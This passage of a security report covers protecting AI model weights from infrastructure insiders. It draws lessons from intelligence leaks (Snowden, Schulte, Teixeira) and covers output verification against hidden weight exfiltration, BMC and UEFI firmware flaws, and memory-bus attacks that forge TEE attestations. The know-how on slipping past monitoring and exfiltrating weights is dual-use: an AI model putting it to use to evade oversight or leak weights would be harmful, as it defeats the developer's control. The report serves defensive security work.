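Signatures could also expose an unapproved server if its answers entered systems that require signed answers. But someone who runs a secret copy of the model and reads its answers directly can avoid those systems. Finding that person's server would still require a record of which machines are in use.

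Output checks can also limit the theft of weights through a model's answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic limits uploads to slow the theft of weights, much as the draft SL5 standard would. The company can't restrict answers to users in the same way, and the researchers estimate that inference servers generate about a terabyte of tokens a day. An attacker who controlled the servers could replace the answers with pieces of the weights. If all of that traffic carried stolen data, the attacker could extract a model the size of Kimi K3 in less than two days.

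The verifier knows each prompt and the random seed, a number that determines which of several likely tokens the model picks, so it can predict nearly every token in an honest answer. Tiny differences in arithmetic between machines sometimes make more than one token possible, and the thief can hide information only in those choices. According to MATS, a research training program, the verifier cut the information a thief could send to less than 0.5 percent of the original amount in tests on a model with 30 billion weights, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent. At that rate, the two-day theft in the example would take more than 200 times as long.

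The method does not stop a storage administrator from copying the weights by another route. But it could make the SL5 draft's limit on outgoing data more practical for a public chatbot, because a developer that verified its outputs could send out more text without raising the risk of theft.

No AI developer appears to have reported fully reconciling its metered power with approved jobs. Anthropic's roadmap doesn't mention doing so, although it sets a goal of comprehensive, centralized records of its critical AI development by January 2027. The technology for monitoring busy machines is immature: the experiments with external probes used single GPUs, and the test of a whole site was a simulation. Checking machines that should be idle is much simpler. A developer could start by looking for racks that draw full power when the scheduler has no job for them, which requires only a rack meter and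 a trustworthy copy of the job list.

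## The view that administrators must be controlled, and the intelligence leaks behind it

Even a trustworthy copy of the job list has an administrator, as do the rack meters, the key service that releases encrypted weights and the gateways of an isolated data center. Some security specialists conclude that the outcome depends mainly on how many administrators there are, how well their employer vets and supervises them, and how many standing privileges they hold. A standing privilege is a permission an account has all the time, rather than for one approved task.

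In *Protecting Against Leakers*, the security technologist Schneier argued that the best defense is to limit the number of people an organization has to trust. Nevo made a similar argument, telling Rodriguez and Harris that recruitment by spies is "a numbers game" because no intelligence service can reach everyone. He added that recruiters seldom ask anyone to betray their values and prefer a story that fits what the person already believes, for example that AI should be free for everyone or that it is advancing too fast. An employee who was honest when hired may accept such a story years later, so vetting at the start isn't enough.

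Much of the evidence for this view comes from US intelligence agencies, which have more experience with insiders than any AI developer and far stronger legal powers. In four leaks since 2012, the person responsible had a technical job running, building or monitoring the agency's computer systems.

### Edward Snowden and the NSA

Snowden was a systems administrator at an NSA site in Hawaii, employed by the contractor Dell. Part of his job was to move large numbers of files between internal servers. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), he began copying classified documents in bulk in July 2012 and removed about 1.5 million before he left the country in May 2013.

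His privileges let him search other employees' network drives, and he persuaded several colleagues to share credentials for information he couldn't reach himself. The NSA had alerts for abnormal network traffic, but his copying didn't trigger them because his job involved moving a lot of data.

The agency logged what people did on ordinary workstations, but this monitoring had a gap for the type of workstation Snowden used. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about the gap. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage Snowden was using and asked him why, and Snowden gave an answer that fit his duties. In March 2013 he moved to an analyst's job with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. He kept returning after hours to his old desk, in a building he had no reason to visit for his new job.

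Booz Allen began looking for Snowden on June 3, when he failed to return from leave. It reported him to NSA security on June 5, the day *The Guardian* published its first story. Investigators later used the agency's records to reconstruct much of what he had done, but the records had been of little help at the time. The NSA responded with 40 security initiatives, and auditors later tested some of them.

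The committee did not interview Snowden or speak directly to his co-workers. Snowden called its report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016).

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA

Schulte wrote software for the CIA unit that builds hacking tools, and he had administrator rights on its development network. In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material from that network under the name Vault 7. A jury convicted Schulte in 2022. Prosecutors said he had kept a way into the system after managers revoked his administrator rights during a workplace dispute, and had used it to copy backups.

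The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) doesn't name him, but The Washington Times (2020) reported that prosecutors had mentioned its findings in his case. The task force found that users shared administrator passwords, that the unit had no effective controls on removable drives, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. When people share a password, it is hard to tell from a log who did something, and closing one person's account may not end that person's access.

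The network had no monitoring of user activity and no robust auditing of its servers, so the CIA learned of the theft about a year later, from WikiLeaks. The agency could say only that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. Yet the network had met all the agency's requirements. The unit ran it outside the CIA's main IT organization, an arrangement the task force called "shadow IT", and the agency's regular security reviews of administrators covered only the main network.

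The task force recommended dividing up the hacking tools so that people could reach only those they needed. It also found that nobody was accountable, because no single officer could ensure that every system was secure. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agency changed. According to the Office of Sen. Ron Wyden's *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, the senator obtained the redacted report only after it had become evidence in court, and then asked the director of national intelligence what he was doing to improve security.

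### Jack Teixeira and the Air National Guard

Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computer and communications systems for an intelligence unit in Massachusetts. The job gave him a top-secret clearance and an account on a network that carried classified intelligence. He had no need to read the intelligence, but nothing stopped him, and he shared hundreds of pages of it with acquaintances on Discord, a chat service.

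The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* describes an inspector general's inquiry into how the unit worked, separate from the criminal case. The inspector general found that people on the night shift could be alone for hours and that the unit had no controls to monitor printing.

Teixeira's colleagues knew more about his conduct than any log showed. Supervisors had caught him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work and told him to stop, but he kept his access. CBS News reported that several members of the unit knew more about what he was doing but did not report it because they feared that security officials might "overreact". The inspector general concluded that a report from any one of them would probably have led officials to restrict his access and shortened the leak by several months.

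The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, after the documents had spread across the internet and reached the press. A judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air Force disciplined 15 people, removed the wing's commander and gave the group's mission to other units.

### Nathan Laatsch and the Defense Intelligence Agency

Laatsch worked in the division responsible for catching insiders. Anderson (2025), in *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made*, reported that Laatsch's job included setting up monitoring of people with access to the agency's systems, some of them under secret internal investigation. He was therefore well placed to know what the monitoring would miss. He copied classified information onto paper by hand, which monitoring of computer use is poorly suited to catch.

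He brought the FBI investigation on himself in March 2025 by emailing what he called a "friendly foreign government" to offer it classified information, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. Agents arranged a hidden drop-off point to intercept the material, according to *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Justice Department announced his arrest in May 2025 in *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*.

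Laatsch pleaded guilty on August 26, 2026. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reported that he faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027. The agency has not publicly explained what it changed in response.

All four men were exposed by something outside the monitoring system: a newspaper story, a WikiLeaks announcement, documents on the internet and an email to a foreign government. The CIA task force admitted that if a hostile state had taken the hacking tools and kept quiet, the agency "might still be unaware of the loss". Someone who sells a model's weights to a foreign government, or secretly uses the model inside the company, has no reason to publish anything. But people hear about controls mostly when they fail, so these cases can't show how many thefts the agencies prevented.

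### What the NSA promised and what auditors found

In June 2013 the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, told Congress that the agency had about 1,000 systems administrators, according to The Washington Times (2013). That summer he planned to cut the number by 90 percent. HuffPost reported that he wanted new technology to take over much of their work. He also announced a rule that administrators could access or move important data only with another administrator present. According to Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, the agency had locked its server rooms so that only a two-person team could enter, but still had some 15,000 sites to fix.

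By June 2015 the NSA had told Congress that 34 of its 40 initiatives were complete. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) reports an audit of seven initiatives that dealt with administrators and other privileged users. The auditors visited four sites.

| Initiative | What the auditors found in 2016 |
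|---|---|
| Create a system of administrator levels with different powers | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people to enter data centers and machine rooms | Partly done; server racks were unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Add a second authentication step for administrators | Partly done; some high-risk users did not have it |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not done effectively |
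| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done; the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable drives | Not done; the number rose |

The NSA's attempt to reduce its number of privileged users failed because it didn't know how many it had before the leak. Officials had kept the count in a spreadsheet they could no longer produce, and the list of people allowed to use removable drives had been corrupted. The NSA took privileges away from some users and made them reapply, then compared the new total with its old, unsupported estimate and reported a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily.

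The Department of Defense Inspector General blamed the lack of an overall strategy, and found that officials had cared more about acting than about working out which risks mattered. The NSA replied that the leak had left it little time to plan. It called its progress "a good news story" and said its layers of defense had significantly reduced the risk. The Inspector General agreed that some of the risk had fallen.

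Defense One (2019) reported that the NSA's inspector general still found data centers and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls. Burgess (2022), in *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues*, listed the same shortcoming more than eight years after Alexander announced the rule.

AI developers have made similar promises, including Anthropic's requirement of two-person approval for access to weights. The NSA's experience is a reason to want evidence that such a rule works. An auditor could ask for a list of everyone with administrator rights today and a year ago, then test some of the doors and accounts.

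### Testing the lessons on AI developers

Fewer standing privileges would help because, as Nevo's arithmetic showed, every person with access adds to the risk. But an organization may not be able to cut as deeply as Alexander planned. Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that anyone could automate 90 percent of an administrator's job, and wrote that computer systems will always need trusted people to run them. Amazon's Nitro System has since achieved part of what Alexander wanted by replacing server logins with a fixed list of commands. That supports the NSA's idea, at least for a company that can design its own servers.

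Temporary privileges may not reduce the number of people who can get access, but they force each person to ask, which leaves a record and lets someone else refuse. Snowden would have struggled to justify searching his colleagues' drives. But moving files was part of his job, so a vague approval such as "server migration" would have covered much of his copying. At an AI developer, each approval should therefore name the machines and files involved and expire when the task is done or the person changes jobs.

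Schneier estimated in *Protecting Against Leakers* that two-person control can double personnel costs. A developer could limit the expense by requiring it only for actions that touch weights, encryption keys or logs, which are a small part of an administrator's work. The approver also has to understand the work, and Microsoft's digital escorts often could not.

A separate team should hold the logs, because an administrator who controls both a system and its logs can erase the evidence. But Snowden's case shows that intact logs aren't enough if alerts flag only activity that is unusual for the job. Laatsch's case shows that members of the monitoring team can be insider threats too, so someone outside that team needs to review what they look at and change.

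Weights may be easier to monitor than documents. Analysts open thousands of documents a day for good reasons, but a complete set of weights should leave storage only for a few purposes, such as starting a model server, making a backup or moving the model to another site. A developer could check every large read against these planned events and investigate any that don't match. This works only if the log covers every route to the files, including the storage administrators' own tools.

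Backups and removable drives need the same protection as the original files. The House Intelligence Committee thought that disabling removable drives for staff who didn't need them, and requiring two people for transfers, would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him altogether. Prosecutors said Schulte targeted the backups themselves. Developers should therefore delete old checkpoints they don't need and encrypt the rest with keys that backup administrators can't use.

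Blocking drives is less effective against some infrastructure insiders. A cloud administrator can copy a storage volume without touching a physical drive, and data center technicians handle drives as part of their work. Blocking drives also does not stop insiders from running unapproved jobs.

The lesson about behavioral warnings is harder to apply. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that somebody usually suspects an insider, so much depends on whether they report it. This fits Teixeira's case well, but Snowden's is less clear. Two weeks before he began copying documents, he was reprimanded for an angry email exchange with a manager. Plenty of honest people argue with managers, even if this reprimand seems significant in hindsight. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 administrators is a thief, and that half of the thieves and 5 percent of everyone else have had such an argument. Only about 1 percent of the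 people with this warning sign would be thieves.

Teixeira's supervisors had much more informative evidence, because reading intelligence he had no reason to read was itself a misuse of his access. The equivalent at an AI company might be a storage engineer who opens checkpoints unrelated to any ticket. That justifies suspending the engineer's access while someone checks, whereas a grievance alone justifies at most a look at the person's recent activity. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet because they feared an overreaction, so a mild, reversible first step may also encourage reporting.

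### Linwei Ding and ordinary permissions

Stricter control of administrators would have done little to stop Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said that from 2022 he copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers to a personal account, while secretly working with technology companies in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

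Ding didn't need administrator privileges on servers or storage, because Google had given him access to the files for his work. The most relevant controls are those for ordinary users, such as permissions limited to a person's current project and alerts when files go to a personal account. His case is evidence that AI companies face a real threat from their own staff, but it provides little evidence of how often infrastructure insiders would steal weights or how hard it would be for them.

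### Where the comparison fails

A single page of intelligence can do serious harm, and a spy can memorize it or, like Laatsch, write it down. Model weights are useful only as a nearly complete set, which can run to terabytes. That size makes theft harder for someone with administrator rights, but it may not prevent it. The CIA task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the folder of finished hacking tools, partly because its several terabytes were harder to export. But the folder was also better protected than the rest, and the task force couldn't rule out a total theft of 34 terabytes, about 22 times the size of Kimi K3.

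Secretly using a model is more like leaking documents, because an insider can carry the model's answers out as easily as Laatsch carried out his notes.

AI developers also lack the government's system of security clearances. They can check references and criminal records, but they can't require the background investigations and polygraph tests that intelligence agencies use. Those methods are imperfect. Snowden's first polygraph for the Hawaii job was inconclusive, but he passed the second, and a government review later called his 2011 background reinvestigation "incomplete". Still, nobody knows how many people the clearance system has kept out or deterred, so its failures don't show that an AI company can do without something similar.

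The law also protects AI companies less than it protects defense secrets. Passing defense secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence. A company whose weights are stolen can turn to trade secret law, as in Ding's case, and otherwise to contracts and dismissal. Someone who runs the company's model on the company's own chips for an unapproved purpose may not have taken anything, and prosecutors could struggle to identify a crime.

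The intelligence agencies were mostly trying to stop subordinates from acting against their leaders. An AI developer also has to consider that its leaders might misuse a model, and administrators may be the only people able to notice. Having fewer administrators means fewer potential witnesses, and two-person approval achieves little if both people report to the executive who wants the secret job run. Schneier predicted in 2013 that some administrators would be whistleblowers. A company that treats every critic as an insider threat could silence the people most likely to report misuse from above. One remedy is to give administrators a way to report concerns to someone outside the chain of command, such as the board or a regulator.

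Many of the people with infrastructure access also work for suppliers. The intelligence agencies have the same problem, since Snowden worked for Dell and then Booz Allen. But the NSA decided who could use its systems, and Congress directed the intelligence agencies to apply their insider-threat measures fully to contractors. An AI developer that rents its machines usually has no such authority over the provider's hypervisor engineers or repair staff. In its contract, it can ask for vetting, two-person approval and access to the logs, but it relies on the provider to carry out these measures.

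## Do firmware and management controllers hold as a boundary?

Amazon's Nitro design, host telemetry and limits on administrators' rights all depend on the code beneath the operating system working as intended and on very few people being able to alter it. Blocking logins to a server's usual software offers less protection if a support engineer can restart the server with different software. If someone can change the firmware, the machine's reports of its own activity may also be false.

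The assumption is more reasonable for firmware than for baseboard management controllers (BMCs). Replacing the firmware on a modern server normally requires a signature from the manufacturer, but a password is normally enough to use a BMC, and researchers keep finding BMCs that can be accessed without one.

### What a BMC can do when nothing is wrong

The table lists the powers a BMC needs for remote repair and what each could mean in the hands of a dishonest employee.

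| Function | Ordinary use | Possible misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Power control | Restart a crashed server | Interrupt a job or sabotage a long training run |
| Remote console | See the screen and type without visiting the building | Reach a login that the main network blocks |
| Virtual media | Present a file to the server as if it were a plugged-in drive, usually to install an operating system | Start the server with other software, which could read unencrypted drives |
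| Firmware updates | Install a security fix | Install an older or altered version, if the hardware accepts it |
| Separate network connection | Reach the server when its main system is off | Act where monitoring of the main network sees nothing |

None of these misuses requires a security flaw. Restarting a server does stop the job running on it, so somebody may notice, but hardware in the largest AI data centers fails so often that the restart could pass for a fault. Encrypted drives also help defend against these misuses, provided the key goes only to approved software that has passed attestation.

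In AI servers, the controller must also identify the exact hardware variant so that the programs managing the GPUs and the links between them get the right settings, according to *nvidia-pcm* (2026). It handles power and cooling too. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* warns that an attacker in control of a BMC could permanently damage hardware with excess voltage or keep servers restarting until someone intervenes in person. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but these dangers follow from the controller's intended functions.

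The AI developer may see little of this activity. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) explains that ordinary security monitoring runs on the host, above the BMC, and that companies often leave BMCs to a hardware team outside their main security organization. On a rented server, the provider usually has the BMC's log. A developer reviewing queries and scheduled jobs would see only that a machine went offline and came back.

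The BMC's readings are also weak evidence for compute reconciliation. NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks largely follow a standard for management modules that operators can replace without changing the motherboard, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). This makes repairs and security upgrades easier, but the module is not on the server's main data path, so its readings may be easier to forge.

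### When a password is no longer necessary

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC software that AMI supplies to server makers. The flaw let someone with no credentials take full administrative control. Maruccia reported in *Critical flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware puts thousands of servers at risk* that it was rated 10 out of 10 for severity, and cautioned that some hardware vendors might not have released a patch.

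On June 25, 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalog. Federal agencies had until July 16 to act, according to NIST's record, which also lists several NetApp storage appliances among the affected products. The danger therefore extended beyond machines that run jobs. The catalog entry is good evidence that somebody attacked BMCs this way, but it does not identify the attackers or show that they reached an AI company.

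Getting to the management network is usually the hard part for an outsider, but many infrastructure insiders are already on it. Suppose 20 employees have BMC passwords and 100 can reach the network. With Nevo's illustrative figure of 98 percent confidence in each person, the chance that at least one bad employee can control the BMCs is about 33 percent. A flaw that makes passwords unnecessary raises that chance to about 87 percent.

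In 2026, the security company runZero found more vulnerabilities in eight families of management products, including those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro and the open-source alternative OpenBMC. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported more than a dozen vulnerabilities in total, and said scans had found 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and 120,000 devices on internal networks. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero's September disclosure, described two kinds of critical flaw in OpenBMC. One allowed the login to be bypassed, and the other let a user gain extra privileges. The second is a particular concern with staff because it could turn a limited support account into a powerful one.

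By November 4, runZero had published all its advisories, but its founder, Moore (2026), wrote that many of the flaws in OpenBMC and products derived from it still had no patch. Some older HPE controllers will never get one. NVIDIA bases its own BMC firmware on OpenBMC. Its version may not have the same flaws, but anyone buying its servers has reason to ask.

Some weaknesses have lasted because they are in a standard rather than a single product. IPMI, a protocol for managing servers remotely, has a weakness that helps attackers work out passwords and has been publicly known since 2013. In July 2026 the security firm Lava looked for BMCs exposed to the internet with this weakness. Techzine reported over 24,000 affected servers (*Old IPMI vulnerability affects over 24,000 servers*), while *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands* (Plumb, 2026) reported more than 36,000. Neither figure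 measures how many of the machines run AI. A well-run developer would keep its BMCs off the internet, but an employee on the internal network could still reach them through the same protocol.

### Changes that survive a new customer

Bare-metal customers use the same physical servers one after another. In a 2019 demonstration called Cloudborne, Eclypsium showed that malicious BMC firmware could remain on a server after one customer left and affect the next. Its researchers rented a machine from IBM, made a harmless change to the BMC firmware, returned the machine, and found the change still there when they later rented it again. IBM responded by rewriting the BMC firmware on its servers before passing them to new customers.

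Eclypsium acted as a customer, and customers have fewer opportunities than staff to change firmware. Employees who repair servers or prepare them between customers handle the same firmware as part of their job. A change one of them made could also remain after they left, because closing their account doesn't alter the code already on a machine.

Rewriting firmware may not remove malware either. Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes two flaws that the security company Binarly found in Supermicro's BMCs. Binarly's Alex Matrosov said the flaws gave attackers "unprecedented persistence" on large numbers of machines, some of them in AI data centers. The article also describes malware that hid in HP servers' management firmware and wiped their disks again after administrators reinstalled the operating system and replaced the drives. HP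 had patched the flaw that malware exploited four years earlier, but the servers' operators had not installed the fix.

### A flaw in the code that starts the server

The main processor also has firmware, which follows the UEFI standard and starts the operating system. Most hardware makers build theirs from EDK II, an open-source project. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic separately found a flaw in EDK II that dates from 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026). The flaw affects machines that load their operating system over the network, a routine step when companies set up many servers at once.

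The flaw can let someone run code on the machine before the operating system loads. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used it to start an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should refuse unsigned software, was on. The project rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

An attacker needs no password, but must reach the machine during its short startup and know its firmware build. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, saw the need for some insider knowledge as a reason for those targeted by outsiders not to panic. This is less reassuring when the threat is data center staff, who know the firmware versions, work on the network and often decide when a server restarts.

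The flawed code had always been public, and Moore noted that researchers had tested it heavily, but it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. A fix existed by the October announcement. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warned that the fix could take months to reach deployed machines, because each manufacturer has to add it to its own firmware. Servers that are out of support may stay vulnerable permanently.

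### How far the defenses go

The simplest protection is to put BMCs on a separate management network. runZero advises limiting access to trusted addresses and monitoring any remaining routes. Moore also recommends disabling IPMI and, where possible, giving each BMC its own virtual network, so that an intruder who takes over one controller can't easily reach the rest. These steps shut out most outsiders, but they don't stop the hardware operations staff, who need the network for their work, or the network administrators who set its rules. For those employees, it helps to add a gateway that records every BMC session and sends the record to another team.

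Another defense is a hardware root of trust, a small circuit whose code runs before anything else and that nobody can change after manufacture. It can refuse firmware that lacks a valid signature and record a fingerprint of any firmware that runs, for use in attestation. NIST's 2018 guidelines on firmware resilience build on this idea and call for components that protect their firmware from unauthorized changes, detect any that occur and recover a good copy. Recovery directly addresses the Cloudborne problem. The guidelines cover how hardware makers should have components handle an update, but the operator still has to decide which employees may order one. Support also varies. Supermicro lists NIST firmware guidelines among the standards for its servers but notes that certain features may not apply to all products.

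As with programs in a TEE, these checks can confirm that firmware is genuine but not that it is safe. A server with the EDK II flaw would start with properly signed firmware and a matching fingerprint, and the attack would come afterward. Similarly, CERT/CC's *Vendor-signed UEFI applications found vulnerable to Secure Boot bypass* (2026) warned in June that attackers could exploit flawed boot programs on any machine that trusts the vendor's certificate. A machine will keep accepting these programs until an administrator updates its list of forbidden programs.

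Old firmware poses the same problem. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) described how reinstalling a version from before a 2024 patch could bring back a flaw in AMD's security processor, which AMD's confidential virtual machines depend on. The attack requires physical access, and AMD considers it outside the scope of the technology's protections. However, a repair technician has physical access, and the old version carries a genuine signature. Hardware should therefore block the reinstallation of versions with known flaws.

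Caliptra is one of two industry efforts to make firmware easier for outsiders to judge. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA introduced it in 2022 as an open design for a root of trust that chipmakers can build into processors and accelerators. Anyone can inspect the design, which is a considerable improvement on the closed security processors in NVIDIA's H100. A buyer still has to trust that the chip matches the design, and Caliptra does not reduce bugs in the firmware that loads later.

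The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, runs a program in which hardware vendors hire approved security firms to review their firmware. The reviewer signs a short report that includes a fingerprint of the version it examined. An operator could combine this with attestation and admit only machines running reviewed firmware. Each review covers only one version, and reviewers miss flaws, as they have in EDK II during the 18 years its code has been open. AI models are now making thorough review easier for attackers as well as defenders.

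### Who holds the signing keys

Whoever holds a signing key can make the hardware accept new firmware. The manufacturer holds the key for accelerators. The server maker usually holds it for BMCs and UEFI firmware, and may have built its version on code from AMI or an open-source project. Large cloud companies sign the firmware for hardware they design, as Amazon does for Nitro.

Microsoft also signs boot programs that most computers accept. This lets one program run on many brands of machine, but a flaw in it can affect all of them. CERT/CC's *A Vulnerability in UEFI Applications allows for secure boot bypass* (2025) reports flawed programs from DTResearch that carried Microsoft's signature and could therefore defeat Secure Boot on any machine following the UEFI standard.

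Manufacturers don't always keep their keys secret, either. Security Boulevard reported on PKfail, in which hundreds of device models from companies including HP, Lenovo and Dell shipped with boot protection that relied on exposed private keys. These were PCs rather than AI servers, but an AI developer has no easy way to check how well its own suppliers guard their keys.

Some designs, such as Caliptra, let a machine's owner require that the root of trust's firmware carry the owner's signature as well as the manufacturer's. A dishonest employee at the manufacturer then can't change that firmware alone. But the people who can use the owner's key are a new group of insiders, so the owner should require two of them to approve each signature.

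### Which duties pass to the developer

The table shows who would typically do the work under each arrangement. It is inferred from how NVIDIA, Oracle and CoreWeave divide responsibilities, and individual contracts can differ.

| Duty | Rented virtual machines | Rented bare metal | Developer's own building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing the operating system on the physical server | Provider | Developer, sometimes with the provider's system image | Developer |
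| Controlling BMC accounts, the management network and its logs | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Installing firmware fixes and blocking old versions | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Restoring clean firmware after a repair or change of user | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Choosing and checking hardware suppliers | Provider | Provider | Developer |
| Writing and signing firmware | Manufacturers, and the provider for its own designs | Manufacturers, and the provider for its own designs | Manufacturers, and the developer for its own designs |

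On bare metal, the developer is responsible for the operating system but needs a contract that requires the provider to supply evidence about everything beneath it: current firmware versions, a record of BMC sessions and proof that each server had clean firmware on arrival.

A developer in its own building takes on nearly all of the work at once. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require it to rank its suppliers by how critical they are, assess them continuously, pass security requirements down to the suppliers' subcontractors, and inspect components for counterfeits and tampering. The developer also has to vet and supervise the BMC administrators.

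The developer also has to learn of flaws in time. Chamorro and Weekly wrote in *Cloudflare's approach to handling BMC vulnerabilities* that a trusted vendor had told the company about critical flaws in the BMC software on Cloudflare's servers. Google's firmware team knew of the EDK II flaw in May, five months before the public did. A developer that leaves a large cloud provider loses the benefit of such a team unless it hires its own.

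AI developers may be able to do part of this work with their own models. Anthropic's model found the EDK II flaw from the code alone and wrote a fix, tests and rules for detecting attacks, which the company's researchers then verified. But if a server accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, the owner can't install a fix until the manufacturer signs it.

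## Does encryption survive physical access to the server?

Attacks on firmware and BMCs mostly start from a network, but a technician who can open a server can also fit a device between the processor and its memory. Those who would encrypt weights against the operator and those who want specially designed buildings disagree mainly about whether encryption withstands such a device. If it does, a developer can rent machines almost anywhere and keep control through the keys. Otherwise, the weights are only as safe as the locks, the guards and the people allowed inside make them, and it makes sense to design the building to protect them.

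Encryption survives some kinds of physical access. A thief who steals an encrypted drive can't read its data without the key. Intel (2026) says its memory encryption works best when a physical attacker sees the encrypted data only once, for example after a restart. The recent attacks used devices that stay in a running server and let the attacker watch the data change or interfere with it.

### What researchers achieved in 2025 and 2026

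In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on servers with DDR5 memory, the current type. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported that hobbyists could build the equipment from secondhand parts for under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of a comparable setup at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

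The researchers recovered secret keys from protected environments on both Intel and AMD processors. On Intel machines, these included the keys used to sign attestations, so the researchers could falsely attest that a program was running in a TEE. They took the keys from fully updated machines. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run AI software without any protection and still pass NVIDIA's checks.

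TEE.fail extended WireTap, an attack on Intel servers with older DDR4 memory that some of the same researchers had published weeks earlier. Kaspersky's *Hacking TEEs in server infrastructure* concluded that WireTap made a known kind of attack drastically cheaper but revealed no new limitation. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and two British universities, also worked only on DDR4. Its hardware cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. The attack could both observe and change what the processor read from memory.

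DDR5 memory blocks Battering RAM's method, but *DDRop*, disclosed in September 2026 by De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, describes a different one that works on it. Their device, built with $159 of parts, makes some memory updates disappear, so the processor goes on using old data. On Intel servers in their default mode, the team read the memory of a protected virtual machine and left it running with no sign of tampering. They also made a virtual machine they controlled pass attestation as an approved one, even in Intel's stronger optional mode. The device interfered with AMD's protected virtual machines too, but the team reported forging attestations only on Intel's.

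None of these teams tried to steal a frontier model. On an H100 server, the readable weights pass through the virtual machine's private memory on their way to the GPU, so a device attached to that memory might expose them. The weights are harder to reach once they are on the GPU, because its memory is inside the chip package and has no slot for such a device.

Forged attestations are a greater danger, because the key service relies on attestation to determine which machines receive the key that decrypts the weights. Someone with a copy of the encrypted weights and a signing key obtained from a processor they owned could try to use a forged attestation to get the decryption key released to an unprotected machine, possibly without ever entering the data center.

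### Why the memory is not better protected

Memory protection can keep data secret (confidentiality), detect whether someone has altered it (integrity), and detect whether someone has replaced it with an older version (freshness). Current server processors provide confidentiality imperfectly and mostly lack integrity and freshness protection.

The imperfection comes from deterministic encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that identical data at the same memory address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. Someone who watches for long enough can therefore learn to recognize recurring values without breaking the encryption.

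Freshness is difficult to guarantee because it requires so much bookkeeping. To detect old data, the processor needs a protected record of which version of each piece of memory is current. Intel's processors handle memory in pieces of 64 bytes, so 256 megabytes contains about 4 million pieces and a terabyte about 16 billion. Intel's original SGX, an earlier form of TEE, protected against old data, but *SecScale* (2024) reports that this protection was hard to extend beyond 256 megabytes because the overhead outweighed the benefit. SGX's successors gave it up to cover the much larger memory of a cloud server.

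The connection between the processor and the GPU avoids this problem. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that the encryption changes with every message, so repeated data looks different each time and an old message fails the check if it is sent again. Each end only needs to keep a count because messages arrive in order. A processor reads and writes its memory in any order, so one count isn't enough.

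Intel's optional mode adds an integrity check to each piece of memory. The check takes up space that error correction would otherwise use, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable. In its own summary of protection against physical attacks, Intel rates confidentiality as partial in both modes, integrity as absent in the default mode and partial in the optional one, and freshness (protection against an attacker restoring old data) as absent in both.

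### What the manufacturers promise

Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail by saying that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change Intel's earlier position. Intel also indicated to Chuang and colleagues that an update cannot fix the memory encryption in existing processors.

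The position is consistent, since both companies had excluded such attacks from their threat models before anyone demonstrated them. But it fits poorly with how people buy the technology. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, notes that the same company usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machine. Under AMD's threat model, that company is untrusted as the hypervisor operator but trusted as the physical host.

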